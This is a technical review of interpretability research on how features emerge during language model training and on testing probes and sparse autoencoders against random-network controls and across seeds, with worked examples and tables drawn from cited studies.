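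The prediction relies on measurements from the same kind of network whose behavior it predicts. To estimate L for a feature, the researchers trained that kind of network on growing datasets in which only that feature was informative, and added up the excess error until it had learned the feature. A "simple" feature is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The experiments show that learning curves measured separately for each feature predict the outcome when features compete, but they don't explain why one feature is easier to learn than another. They also cover only small networks and small images. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining lowers L for complex features, so that a pretrained network could switch to them with less data, but they did not test this.

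Networks trained on different amounts of data may therefore rely on different features. In the illustration above, the network trained on 500 images relies on colour, while the one trained on 5,000 relies on shape, so a correct analysis of one would not apply to the other. This kind of change can also happen within a single network when further training uses only part of the original data, as in ungrokking.

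## When do features appear while a language model is being trained?

In the Pythia models, most of the features researchers have tracked begin to form after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, or roughly 1% of the way through. More abstract features keep forming long after accuracy on the relevant task has levelled off. These timings depend on both the model and the method used to track the features, and they don't measure how many examples a feature needs.

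### Following a feature from one checkpoint to the next

A feature can change direction between checkpoints, so looking for the same direction in each one can miss it. The simplest solution is to refit a probe on each checkpoint's activations. This shows when the probe can first read the information, but not when the network starts to use it.

Circuit analysis tests which components a model uses for a task. A circuit is a small set of components that accounts for the model's performance on that task. Many of these components are attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used pairs of prompts with different correct answers and estimated how much replacing each connection's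 activation with the one from the other prompt would affect performance. They kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

A crosscoder finds features without labels. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once. For each token, it combines the activations h_c from all checkpoints c into one shared code, then rebuilds each activation separately:

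z = ReLU(Σ W_enc,c h_c + b)

ĥ_c = W_dec,c z + b_c

Each dictionary element therefore keeps its identity across checkpoints but has a different direction at each one. The sparsity penalty multiplies each code entry by the length of the element's direction, so training shortens the direction at any checkpoint where the element isn't useful. The length indicates how strongly the feature is present. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared this length with the error of refitted probes that predicted whether an element was active. Longer directions went with smaller errors, with an average correlation of −0.87.

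A feature can be present without affecting the output, so Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measure its influence as well. For a prompt with one right and one wrong next token, they compute

m = log p(wrong) − log p(right).

A feature's indirect effect is how much m rises when the feature's code entry is set to zero. Its relative effect at a checkpoint is the absolute value of this effect, estimated from gradients, divided by the total over all checkpoints. For example, effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 at three checkpoints become relative effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Because the sign is ignored, a feature that first hurts the answer and later helps it can get the same relative effects as one that always helps.

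### Copying and early grammar

Induction heads are the best-known example of a component that forms suddenly. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and then "Mrs" again, an induction head looks back to the token after the first "Mrs" and makes "Dalloway" more likely. In 2022, Anthropic researchers found that these heads form abruptly and early in training, while the model is getting better at using its context. According to later work recounted by Biderman and colleagues, however, models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised it in their weights.

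Researchers found a similar result for grammar. Language models developed internal syntactic structure suddenly, before their grammatical ability jumped. By changing when the structure formed, the researchers confirmed that it contributed to the jump.

Estimates of when induction heads form have ranged from 64 million to 3 billion tokens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, explain much of this range with a formula for the number of tokens,

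N ≈ 574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38,

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 1,024-token sequences, the formula gives 46 million tokens for batches of 16 and about 410 million for batches of 512. The larger batches need nine times as many tokens but only about a quarter as many training steps. Model size made no significant difference. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986.

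The training data also have to contain enough repetition for induction heads to form. The heads did not form when sequences were 16 tokens or shorter, or when too few sequences contained repeated word pairs. Once enough sequences did, more repetition made the heads stronger but did not clearly change when they appeared.

### From word endings to grammatical classes

Bayazit and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B, which each have about a billion parameters. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 elements on activations from the middle layer, using 400 million tokens of text for each crosscoder.

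The two English models had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, for example "have" rather than "has" after "The octopi". Some prompts had a distracting noun between the subject and the verb. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million training tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. It learned some cases, such as irregular plurals, by about 1 billion tokens, and harder ones with distracting nouns by 4 billion. The researchers therefore compared checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

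At 1 billion tokens, many of the influential features detected particular tokens or parts of words. One was active on "-ans", as in "vans", and another on the singular noun "woman". A feature for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students" and "bloggers", had relative effects of (0.02, 0.68, 0.30) at the three checkpoints, so it mattered most at 4 billion. A feature for prepositions had relative effects of (0.00, 0.01, 0.99), so it mattered almost only at the last one, even though accuracy had hardly changed since 4 billion tokens. Steady accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the features behind it have stopped changing.

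OLMo-1B showed a similar shift over a longer period, with more abstract noun classes appearing between 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens. In BLOOM-1B, many early features worked in only one language, and later ones covered several. At 341 billion tokens, languages in the Latin script shared more of their most influential features than they had at 55 billion, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer with the other languages.

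Bayazit and colleagues checked the relative effects by removing the ten most influential features one at a time. In one comparison, between Pythia at 128 million and 1 billion training tokens, the result of removal had a rank correlation of 0.93 with relative effect and 0.32 with relative direction length. This mostly confirms that the gradient estimate works, since the indirect effect is itself an estimate of what removal would do.

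A more serious limitation is that the crosscoder reconstructs activations imperfectly. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, Pythia's prediction loss rose by 0.03 after 1 billion tokens of training, 0.16 after 4 billion and 0.54 after 286 billion. (The main text gives about 0.35 for widely separated checkpoints, but the appendix lists 0.54.) A rise of 0.54 means the model assigns the correct next token about 42% less probability, on geometric average. The crosscoder therefore misses much of what the final model uses, and it can't date the features it misses. People also labelled the features by hand, and some features, particularly early ones, had no clear interpretation.

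### What changes around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues used 32 checkpoints, which gives a finer timeline. In both Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, most features that were not already present at initialisation began to form around step 1,000, after about 2.1 billion tokens of training. Before that, the models mainly learned how often each token and each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs.

Most features also turned sharply around step 1,000, to directions nearly orthogonal to their earlier ones. They rotated more gradually after that, and their final directions still resembled those from just after the turn.

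Simple features tended to form first. In Pythia-6.9B, features that depend on the previous token formed mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But complexity explains only about 10% of the variation in timing. When a language model rated the complexity of 100 features, the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the step at which each feature peaked.

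The date for induction features seems to conflict with Tigges and colleagues, who found induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, or around step 1,000. Both dates could be right, because an induction head is the component that does the copying, while an induction feature is a dictionary element that is active on particular repeated patterns. A head could start working before the model has a separate feature for each kind of pattern it copies.

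A feature's meaning can settle well before its direction does. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, matched elements that were active on the same tokens, and focused on about 50 persistent elements in each model. At step 1,000, these elements were already active on much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions were close to random relative to their final ones.

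Stecher and colleagues also argue that these elements form an early scaffold for the rest of the network, but the evidence for this is weaker. An element counts as persistent only if it appears in at least four of the six checkpoints after initialisation, so the definition favors early elements by excluding any that first appear after step 40,000. In Pythia-160M, removing the 32 persistent elements with the clearest meanings had almost no effect on the loss. Most of the damage came from removing the other 19, many of which respond to text-encoding errors and fragments of characters.

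The output layer changes during the same period. It stores a vector w for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is h·w, where h is the final activation. Suppose h is (1, 2) after a plural subject. If w is (1, 0) for "is" and (0, 0.4) for "are", the scores are 1 and 0.8, so the model ranks "is" above "are". If w for "are" later becomes (0, 1), its score rises to 2 and the model ranks "are" first, even though h is the same.

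In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that a refitted probe could read the subject's number from Pythia-1B's activations before the model's answers showed it. At training step 1,000, the model preferred "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", but when they combined the same activation with the output layer from the end of training, it preferred "are".

They found that Pythia's output layer reorganises between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or 1.2 to 3.3 billion tokens. This period falls between the first two main Pythia checkpoints that Bayazit and colleagues used. The indirect effects they measured depend on the model's output probabilities, so a feature with little effect at 1 billion tokens may already exist before the output layer can use it. Direction lengths and activation patterns also change at around this time, and measuring them doesn't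 involve the output layer, so changes in that layer can't explain the whole transition.

### The same role in a different head

Tigges and colleagues followed attention heads through the rest of training. One of their tasks uses prompts like "Ann and Bob went out, and Ann gave a book to", where the model should answer "Bob". In Pythia's circuit for this task, some heads detect the repeated name, others direct attention away from it, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name.

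In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model still solved the task. In another task, which involves choosing a later year, one head lost its role towards the end of training while another took it up.

The overall method for producing the answer stayed much the same. At each checkpoint, the researchers identified the heads in each role and measured how much of the relevant effect passed through them. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. These shares did not shift much when individual heads changed roles.

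A description such as "name-mover heads copy the answer" can therefore remain correct after "head 6 in layer 4 copies the answer" becomes false. But the test covers only one simple task in detail, and shares of 50% to 70% do not rule out other mechanisms. Circuits for harder tasks may be less stable.

### Breakthroughs behind a smooth loss curve

A smooth loss curve can also hide sudden changes, because it averages over many examples that improve at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separate these changes with a method called POLCA. It divides each example's change in loss among directions in weight space. To a first approximation, the part belonging to direction b is

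(b·∇L)(b·Δθ),

where ∇L is the gradient of the example's loss and Δθ is the change in the weights. Suppose the gradient has components of 3 and −1 along two directions, and the weights move by −0.1 and −0.2. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.2. An ordinary loss curve shows only a fall of 0.1.

The full method adds a second-order correction and uses the directions in which the loss has the most curvature. It then groups examples whose losses change at similar times along the same direction.

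The researchers first tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter transformer that added three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases that require carrying a 1. Those cases made up at most 51% of any group, compared with up to 97% when the examples were grouped with POLCA. About 36% of POLCA's groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

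In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 retained directions had at least one group of predictions with a simple grammatical pattern. One group contained predictions of "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause.

The 97% figure is the best result among all groups, and POLCA has more chances to find a good one because it groups the examples separately along each direction. For each direction, it also discards the examples whose loss rises, about half of them. The arithmetic result is still convincing because carrying is a known part of the task, while the English labels required some human judgment. In both cases, a sudden fall in loss shows that the model has improved on a group of examples, but not which internal feature is responsible.

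### Why token counts are not sample complexities

The table compares the dates.

| Feature or ability | Model | Tokens at emergence | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement above 90% | Pythia-1B | by 4 billion | Model's answers (Bayazit and colleagues) |
| Subject number readable | Pythia-1B | by 1–3 billion | Refitted probe (He and colleagues) |
| Induction heads | GPT-2 type, 50 million parameters | 0.05–0.4 billion with 1,024-token sequences | Attention scores and fitted formula (Aoyama and colleagues) |
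| Induction heads | Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters | soon after 2 billion | Circuit analysis (Tigges and colleagues) |
| Name-mover heads | Pythia, several sizes | 2–8 billion | Circuit analysis (Tigges and colleagues) |
| Previous-token features | Pythia-6.9B | 2–10 billion | Crosscoder (Ge and colleagues) |
| Induction features | Pythia-6.9B | mostly 21–210 billion | Crosscoder (Ge and colleagues) |
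| Plural nouns for people | Pythia-1B | between 1 and 4 billion | Crosscoder, relative effect (Bayazit and colleagues) |
| Prepositions | Pythia-1B | between 4 and 286 billion | Crosscoder, relative effect (Bayazit and colleagues) |

Most training tokens are irrelevant to any one feature, so the total token count is a poor measure of how many relevant examples the feature needed. In 2.1 billion tokens, a pattern that occurs once per thousand tokens appears about 2 million times, but one that occurs once per ten million appears only 210 times. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tested this idea on facts such as the capitals of countries, by checking whether a simple linear map could turn the model's representation of the subject into the object. Once a relation's subjects and objects appeared together often enough on average, such a map was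 very likely to work, even early in training. For this kind of feature, the number of co-occurrences is therefore a better measure of the data needed than the total number of tokens.

The learning rate can change when a feature appears, even if the data stay the same. He et al. trained small models from the same starting weights on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the learning rate of the output layer. A higher rate made the output layer develop earlier and the model's answers agree with the probe sooner, with little effect on the final loss. They trained each model only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Training also usually begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero, so early tokens change the weights less than they would at the full rate. The warm-up lasted 1,430 steps in these runs.

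Model size had little effect on when induction heads formed, but it can determine whether a feature forms at all. Pythia-70M never learned the task with Ann and Bob. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) found thresholds in model size as well as training time for features that represent categories.

The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely a feature's appearance can be dated. Pythia has public checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 but none in between. A feature first seen at step 1,000 could have formed at any point between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, when much of the network is changing. Aoyama and colleagues left out OLMo because its first checkpoint after initialisation came at 4 billion tokens, probably after the induction heads had formed. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured their arithmetic model every 20 steps, which would take a lot of computing resources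 for a large model.

### Studying training or the finished model

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should explain how training produces a model's behavior instead of only analyzing the finished model and correcting its faults. They want to predict a model's properties before training ends, then intervene when training goes wrong, and eventually design training that produces the properties people want.

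One example is neurons that respond to a single class of image. They seemed a promising way to interpret a network, but later work found that they reduced performance and were left over from early training. Analysing the finished network had made them look more important than they were.

They also disagree with people who think engineering is enough, arguing that fixes found by trial and error often fail at a different scale. They answer the objection that networks are too complicated for theory by pointing out that developers can already predict a model's final loss from its size and computing budget. They accept that safety teams sometimes need quick corrections after training, but think these should not replace work on the causes.

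The argument has some weak points. Biderman and colleagues attribute many recurring safety failures, including prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, to the habit of fixing problems after training. They don't compare this approach with one based on better knowledge of training on the same failure, so it is unclear how many of these problems such knowledge would prevent. Predicting total loss is also much easier than predicting a particular feature, and Kangaslahti and colleagues show how much total loss can hide. Biderman and colleagues themselves describe an attempt to predict which passages a model would memorise, which the researchers who made it judged insufficient.

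Tigges and colleagues' results also suggest that an analysis of one late checkpoint can often apply to others, as long as it describes roles rather than individual heads. Studying training is most useful for learning why a feature formed, or whether it had formed by a given checkpoint. It requires saved checkpoints and training data, which few developers release. Most of the evidence here comes from Pythia, whose largest model has 12 billion parameters.

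## What do probes and autoencoders report before a feature has been learned?

Probes and sparse autoencoders can both find interpretable features in a network whose weights are random. A linear probe on an untrained network often does much better than chance, and a sparse autoencoder produces elements that are easy to label. A finding is therefore evidence of learning only if the tool does better on the trained network than on a suitable untrained one. Even then, the trained network may not use what the tool finds.

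### Random weights keep most of the input

In the toy network that separates pets from trees, replace the trained layer with one whose weights are arbitrary:

h = (x₁ − 2x₂, x₂ + x₃, 2x₁ − x₃).

None of these three numbers stands for anything in particular, but a probe with w = (−0.2, 0.6, 0.6) and b = −0.5 gives +0.5 for every pet and −0.5 for every tree, because w·h equals x₁ + x₂. Almost any other random weights in the layer would also let a probe separate pets from trees. If a linear layer has at least as many neurons as inputs, random weights almost never destroy information, so a probe can undo the mixing.

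An untrained language model gives each token its own random vector. A probe can learn to recognise these vectors and so predict any property that depends mostly on the token, such as its usual part of speech.

Some properties are harder for a probe to read from an untrained network. Such a probe is a fixed-feature method, so in 1,000 dimensions it would need on the order of a billion examples to read the cubic t³ − 3t. If a probe reads a property like this from a trained network with far fewer examples, random weights can't explain its success.

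### A wide probe can fit any labels

Suppose a layer's activations have 4,096 numbers each and a researcher labels 1,000 of them by flipping a coin. Put the activations in a table H with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns. If they are in general position, no row is a weighted sum of the others, so H has rank 1,000 and the equation

Hw = y

has a solution w for every possible list y of labels. A linear probe can therefore get all 1,000 coin flips right. With the constant b, the same argument works for up to 4,097 examples. Even with 8,194, half of all possible labellings are still separable.

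The probe's accuracy on the training examples is meaningless here. The researcher can see this by testing the probe on held-out examples, which are kept out of training, where it gets only about 50% of the coin flips right.

A probe trained on too few examples can also miss a feature that the network has learned. Suppose the activations are standard Gaussian noise and the label is the sign of their component along one direction. A probe that averages label times activation over 1,000 examples has an overlap of about 0.37 with that direction and classifies 62% of new examples correctly. With 10,000 examples it classifies 78% correctly, and with 100,000 it classifies 92% correctly. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so real probes usually need less data. But a low score at an early checkpoint may still mean that the probe had too few examples.

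### Controls that test the probe

Testing a probe on held-out text doesn't rule out memorisation, because the same words appear in the training and test sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem in ELMo, a language model from 2018. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

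| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 neurons does nearly as well on nonsense tags. Training on fewer sentences also improved selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and nonsense tags, because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorize tags for thousands of separate words. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, training on fewer sentences mainly reduced accuracy.

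Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes words easier to identify.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this control's assumption that activations contain no information about the random tags. The paper's probe, which prompts the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by this measure, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. A random tag depends on the word, and activations identify the word, so a high score on random tags isn't entirely due to the probe.

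The control also has to preserve any shortcut that a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run recovers the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Performance is measured by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control's AUC, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

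Description length applies the earlier idea of learning as compression to probes, and it reflects how quickly a probe learns. Suppose a sender transmits 1,000 yes-or-no labels in batches. Before each batch, sender and receiver train the same probe on the labels sent so far. Each new label then takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave that label. A probe that performs at chance for 100 examples and is 90% accurate from then on needs about 100 + 900 × 0.469, or 522 bits. A probe that reaches 90% only after 900 examples needs about 947 bits. Both have the same final accuracy, but the first extracts the property much more easily. Coin-flip labels take at least 1,000 bits on average, however wide the probe is.

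### A test against 100 random networks

These controls test the probe, but researchers have to compare networks to find out whether training produced a property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis didn't correct for the number of brain regions tested, so it found some that seemed to respond.

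In the proposed test, researchers run the same analysis on B copies of the network with random weights and compute

p = (1 + m)/(B + 1),

where m is the number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05.

The paper applies the test to three properties, each with 100 random networks. The first is whether a film review is positive, read from the average activation over a sentence in BERT, another language model from 2018. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks at any layer. This is weak evidence that BERT's training adds nothing. An average of random word vectors still carries information about which words occur, and one word like "terrible" is often enough to classify a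 review. The test could also have missed a real difference because each probe had only 900 training sentences for activations of 768 numbers, so it could fit most random labellings. The trained network's advantage did grow in later layers.

For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks.

The third test probes Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of places. In this test, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, and only their later layers were random. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates, which fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was statistically clear, at about 25 standard deviations.

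This comparison shows only what the later layers add. The embeddings are also trained, so the 45% may itself reflect something the network learned, and testing that would require random embeddings too. Another control on the paper's list, a random rotation of a layer's activations, doesn't change the accuracy of a standard linear probe, so it is more useful for testing claims about individual neurons.

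### Autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen elements, based on text that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activated the element. The score is the AUC of these judgments.

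Trained and random networks often had similar scores. The published examples from Pythia-6.9B include two randomly chosen elements from each of eight layers. Their average AUC is 0.85 for the trained model and 0.87 for a version with the trained embeddings but random weights in its layers.

The random version scores well because its elements are simple. A token starts with the same vector wherever it occurs, and random layers preserve enough of this for the SAE to learn elements that are each active on a single token. One element in layer 28 is active only on "&" and has a perfect score of 1.0. When Heap and colleagues gave a token a new random vector each time it occurred, the scores fell to about 0.5.

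The complexity of the elements still distinguishes trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues measured it with token entropy, which is near zero when an element is active on a single token and higher when its activity is spread over many. The table shows averages by depth for the same 16 elements.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | AUC, layers 0–12 | AUC, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
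|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Each value covers only eight elements, but in the full results entropy also rises through the layers of the trained model and not through those of the random ones. In the later layers, the random network has the higher AUC because single tokens are easier to describe than abstract properties. Only the trained model had elements that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

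Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which trained and random networks differed. SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones, and description scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones. In the Pythia experiments, the gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest model than for the largest. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't enough evidence that a model has learned features, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing real in trained models.

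*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse, keeping the trained model, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and making parts of the SAE random. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's output, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

However, one of their versions is only partly random, because its dictionary directions could move as long as their cosine with the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. Those directions could still reach an overlap of about 0.6 with almost any useful direction, while two random directions in this model typically overlap by 0.02. Versions whose random parts stayed fixed also scored well, and they are better evidence that the usual scores are too easy to do well on.

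An SAE can also miss features that exist. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of these directions, almost all of them common ones, although the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. If an SAE has no element for a property, the network may still have learned it. (Two SAEs trained on the same network can also disagree, as the next section explains.)

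### Reading an answer and using it

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compares what a probe can read from Pythia models with what the models answer. Each prompt lists six pairs such as "Ann: paint", adds some distracting text, and then asks for one name's task. The pairs are new in every prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a probe to predict the right task from the activation at the end of the question, and refitted it at every checkpoint. Their reinforcement-learning experiment also includes a frozen probe.

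Choosing at random among the six tasks in the prompt gives 17% accuracy. This is a sensible baseline because even random attention can carry information to the last token about which words occurred, but not about which task goes with which name. Probe accuracy ended near or below this baseline in the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but rose during training to between 65% and 71% in those with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion. A separate implementation, which chose the layer differently, reached 97% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, so the exact values depend on the method.

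Ravulapalli and Chadha then steered the models on prompts they had answered wrongly. They added a vector half as long as the activation, pointing from the model's answer towards a target. The target was the correct answer in the oracle version and the probe's prediction in the probe-guided version. The table shows how many wrong answers each version corrected in Pythia-1.4B.

| Training step | Wrong answers | Oracle | Probe-guided | Random direction |
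|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 (3%) | 3 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 (80%) | 56 (19%) | 12 (4%) |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 (89%) | 174 (64%) | 21 (8%) |

Oracle repairs show only that the later layers respond to the direction. They don't show that the model contained the answer, because the researchers supplied it. Probe-guided steering doesn't require researchers to supply the answer, but it can make right answers wrong. At step 8,000, it lowered accuracy across all prompts from 25.5% to 23.8%. At the final step, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

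The improvement could come from a better probe or from a model that responds more strongly to steering. Another set of 400 prompts per checkpoint suggests that it came mainly from the response to steering up to step 8,000, and mainly from the probe after that. On wrong answers, the probe was right 23% of the time at steps 1,000 and 8,000, and 83% at the end. This evidence is only suggestive, because the layers differed between checkpoints and the researchers didn't save the target and outcome for each prompt.

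### Why a correct probe doesn't prove that the model ignores information

At the end of training, the probe is often right when the model is wrong. This may be because the probe was trained on labelled examples of this exact task and is compared only with the model's top answer, which leaves out most of what the output contains. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model contains the answer but doesn't use it.

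Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample in which a probe is more accurate than the model even though no information is lost between the final activation and the output scores. The correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final activation is Z itself. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. Because Z − 2 is always negative, the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time, while a probe on the activation is always right. But the score for answer 1 is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1, so the correct answer can also be recovered from the scores every time.

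A fairer test compares a probe on the final activation with a probe on the model's scores. On 193 wrong answers from the last checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, the activation probe was right 14.0% of the time and the score probe 18.1%, and their prediction losses did not differ detectably. The test gave no sign that the scores had lost the answer, but it was too weak to rule that out. Both probes were close to the 17% baseline, probably because they had only 20 training examples per answer and the wording changed between training and test.

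A shortage of examples can badly distort such a comparison, as it did at step 1,000. The probe on the activation had a much higher loss than the probe on the scores. The model computes its scores from that activation, so the activation can't contain less information, and its probe's higher loss must come from a bad fit.

Successful steering shows how the later layers respond to a large added vector, but not whether they rely on that direction in a normal run. In the additional set of prompts, the probe was right and the final model wrong in 225 cases. In 78 of these, the model gave the correct task at least a sixth of the probability. This suggests that the model doesn't always ignore the correct answer, which may have influenced the output but been outweighed by a more probable one.

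## Do repeated autoencoder runs find the same features?

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same activations from different random starting weights usually share only some of their dictionary elements, with most estimates between 30% and 80%. Elements that are often active tend to reappear across runs, while many of those that don't reappear are rarely active and add little to the reconstruction. The network under study is the same in every run, so the differences come entirely from the SAEs.

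### Matching two dictionaries

Researchers identify each run by its seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. Different runs list their elements in different orders, so researchers have to match the elements before comparing the runs. They usually measure the cosine similarity between decoder directions and count 0.7 or above as a match, which is far higher than two random directions would reach.

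In the toy network from the first section, an SAE with room for five elements gave "Dog" and "Cat" an element each. With room for only four, one run might learn an element for "Dog" and another run one for "Cat". If all the words are equally common, the two dictionaries are equally good. These are the cosines between them:

| Run 1 | dog (run 2) | cat (run 2) | capital (run 2) | Cat (run 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
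| dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| capital | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.2 |

The simplest method takes the best match in run 2 for each element of run 1. "Dog" is close to "dog", so all four elements pass the threshold and the runs appear to agree completely. One-to-one assignment uses each element of run 2 only once and chooses the pairing with the highest total cosine. "Dog" then has to pair with "Cat", at a cosine of 0.2, so only three of the four elements are shared. The average cosine is 0.80. The same two dictionaries score 100%, 75% or 0.80, depending on the measure.

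With many runs, researchers can also calculate an element's reappearance probability, the share of other runs that contain a match for it. An element matched in 57 of 95 other runs has a reappearance probability of 0.6.

Comparing features by direction can miss a difference in meaning. The two "capital" elements have a cosine similarity of 1, but the one in run 1 is active on "Tree" and "Cat", while the one in run 2 is active on "Tree" and "Dog".

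### Why the estimates differ

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) used a strict rule to decide which elements two runs share. They paired the elements once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted an element as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two runs of an SAE with 131,000 elements trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their elements, and two runs of an SAE with about 33,000 elements trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the elements in a typical run had no partner in any of the other eight.

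In these experiments, wider dictionaries and more active elements per token reduced the overlap between the features found in different runs, and longer training increased it. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest code entries.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports results that look much better. It measures consistency as the average absolute cosine similarity between features matched one-to-one. TopK SAEs scored 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B.

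The choice of measure explains only part of this gap. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia runs, pairs on which the two assignments agreed had an average cosine of 0.72, and the other pairs averaged 0.33. The overall average must therefore be below 0.72, so these dictionaries agreed less than those of Song and colleagues, which scored 0.82. Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries also had twice as many elements. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of SAE, so their score is closer to the best that careful tuning can achieve than to what an ordinary run gives.

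In Song and colleagues' tests on artificial data with known features, consistency was highest when the dictionary had as many elements as there were true features and k equalled the number of features active at once. With twice as many elements as features, the runs recovered the true features well (an average cosine of 0.95) but agreed less with each other (0.77), because several elements could represent the same feature and different runs kept different ones. With a tenth as many elements as features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. On real activations from Pythia-160M, the average cosine between matched elements rose with frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common.

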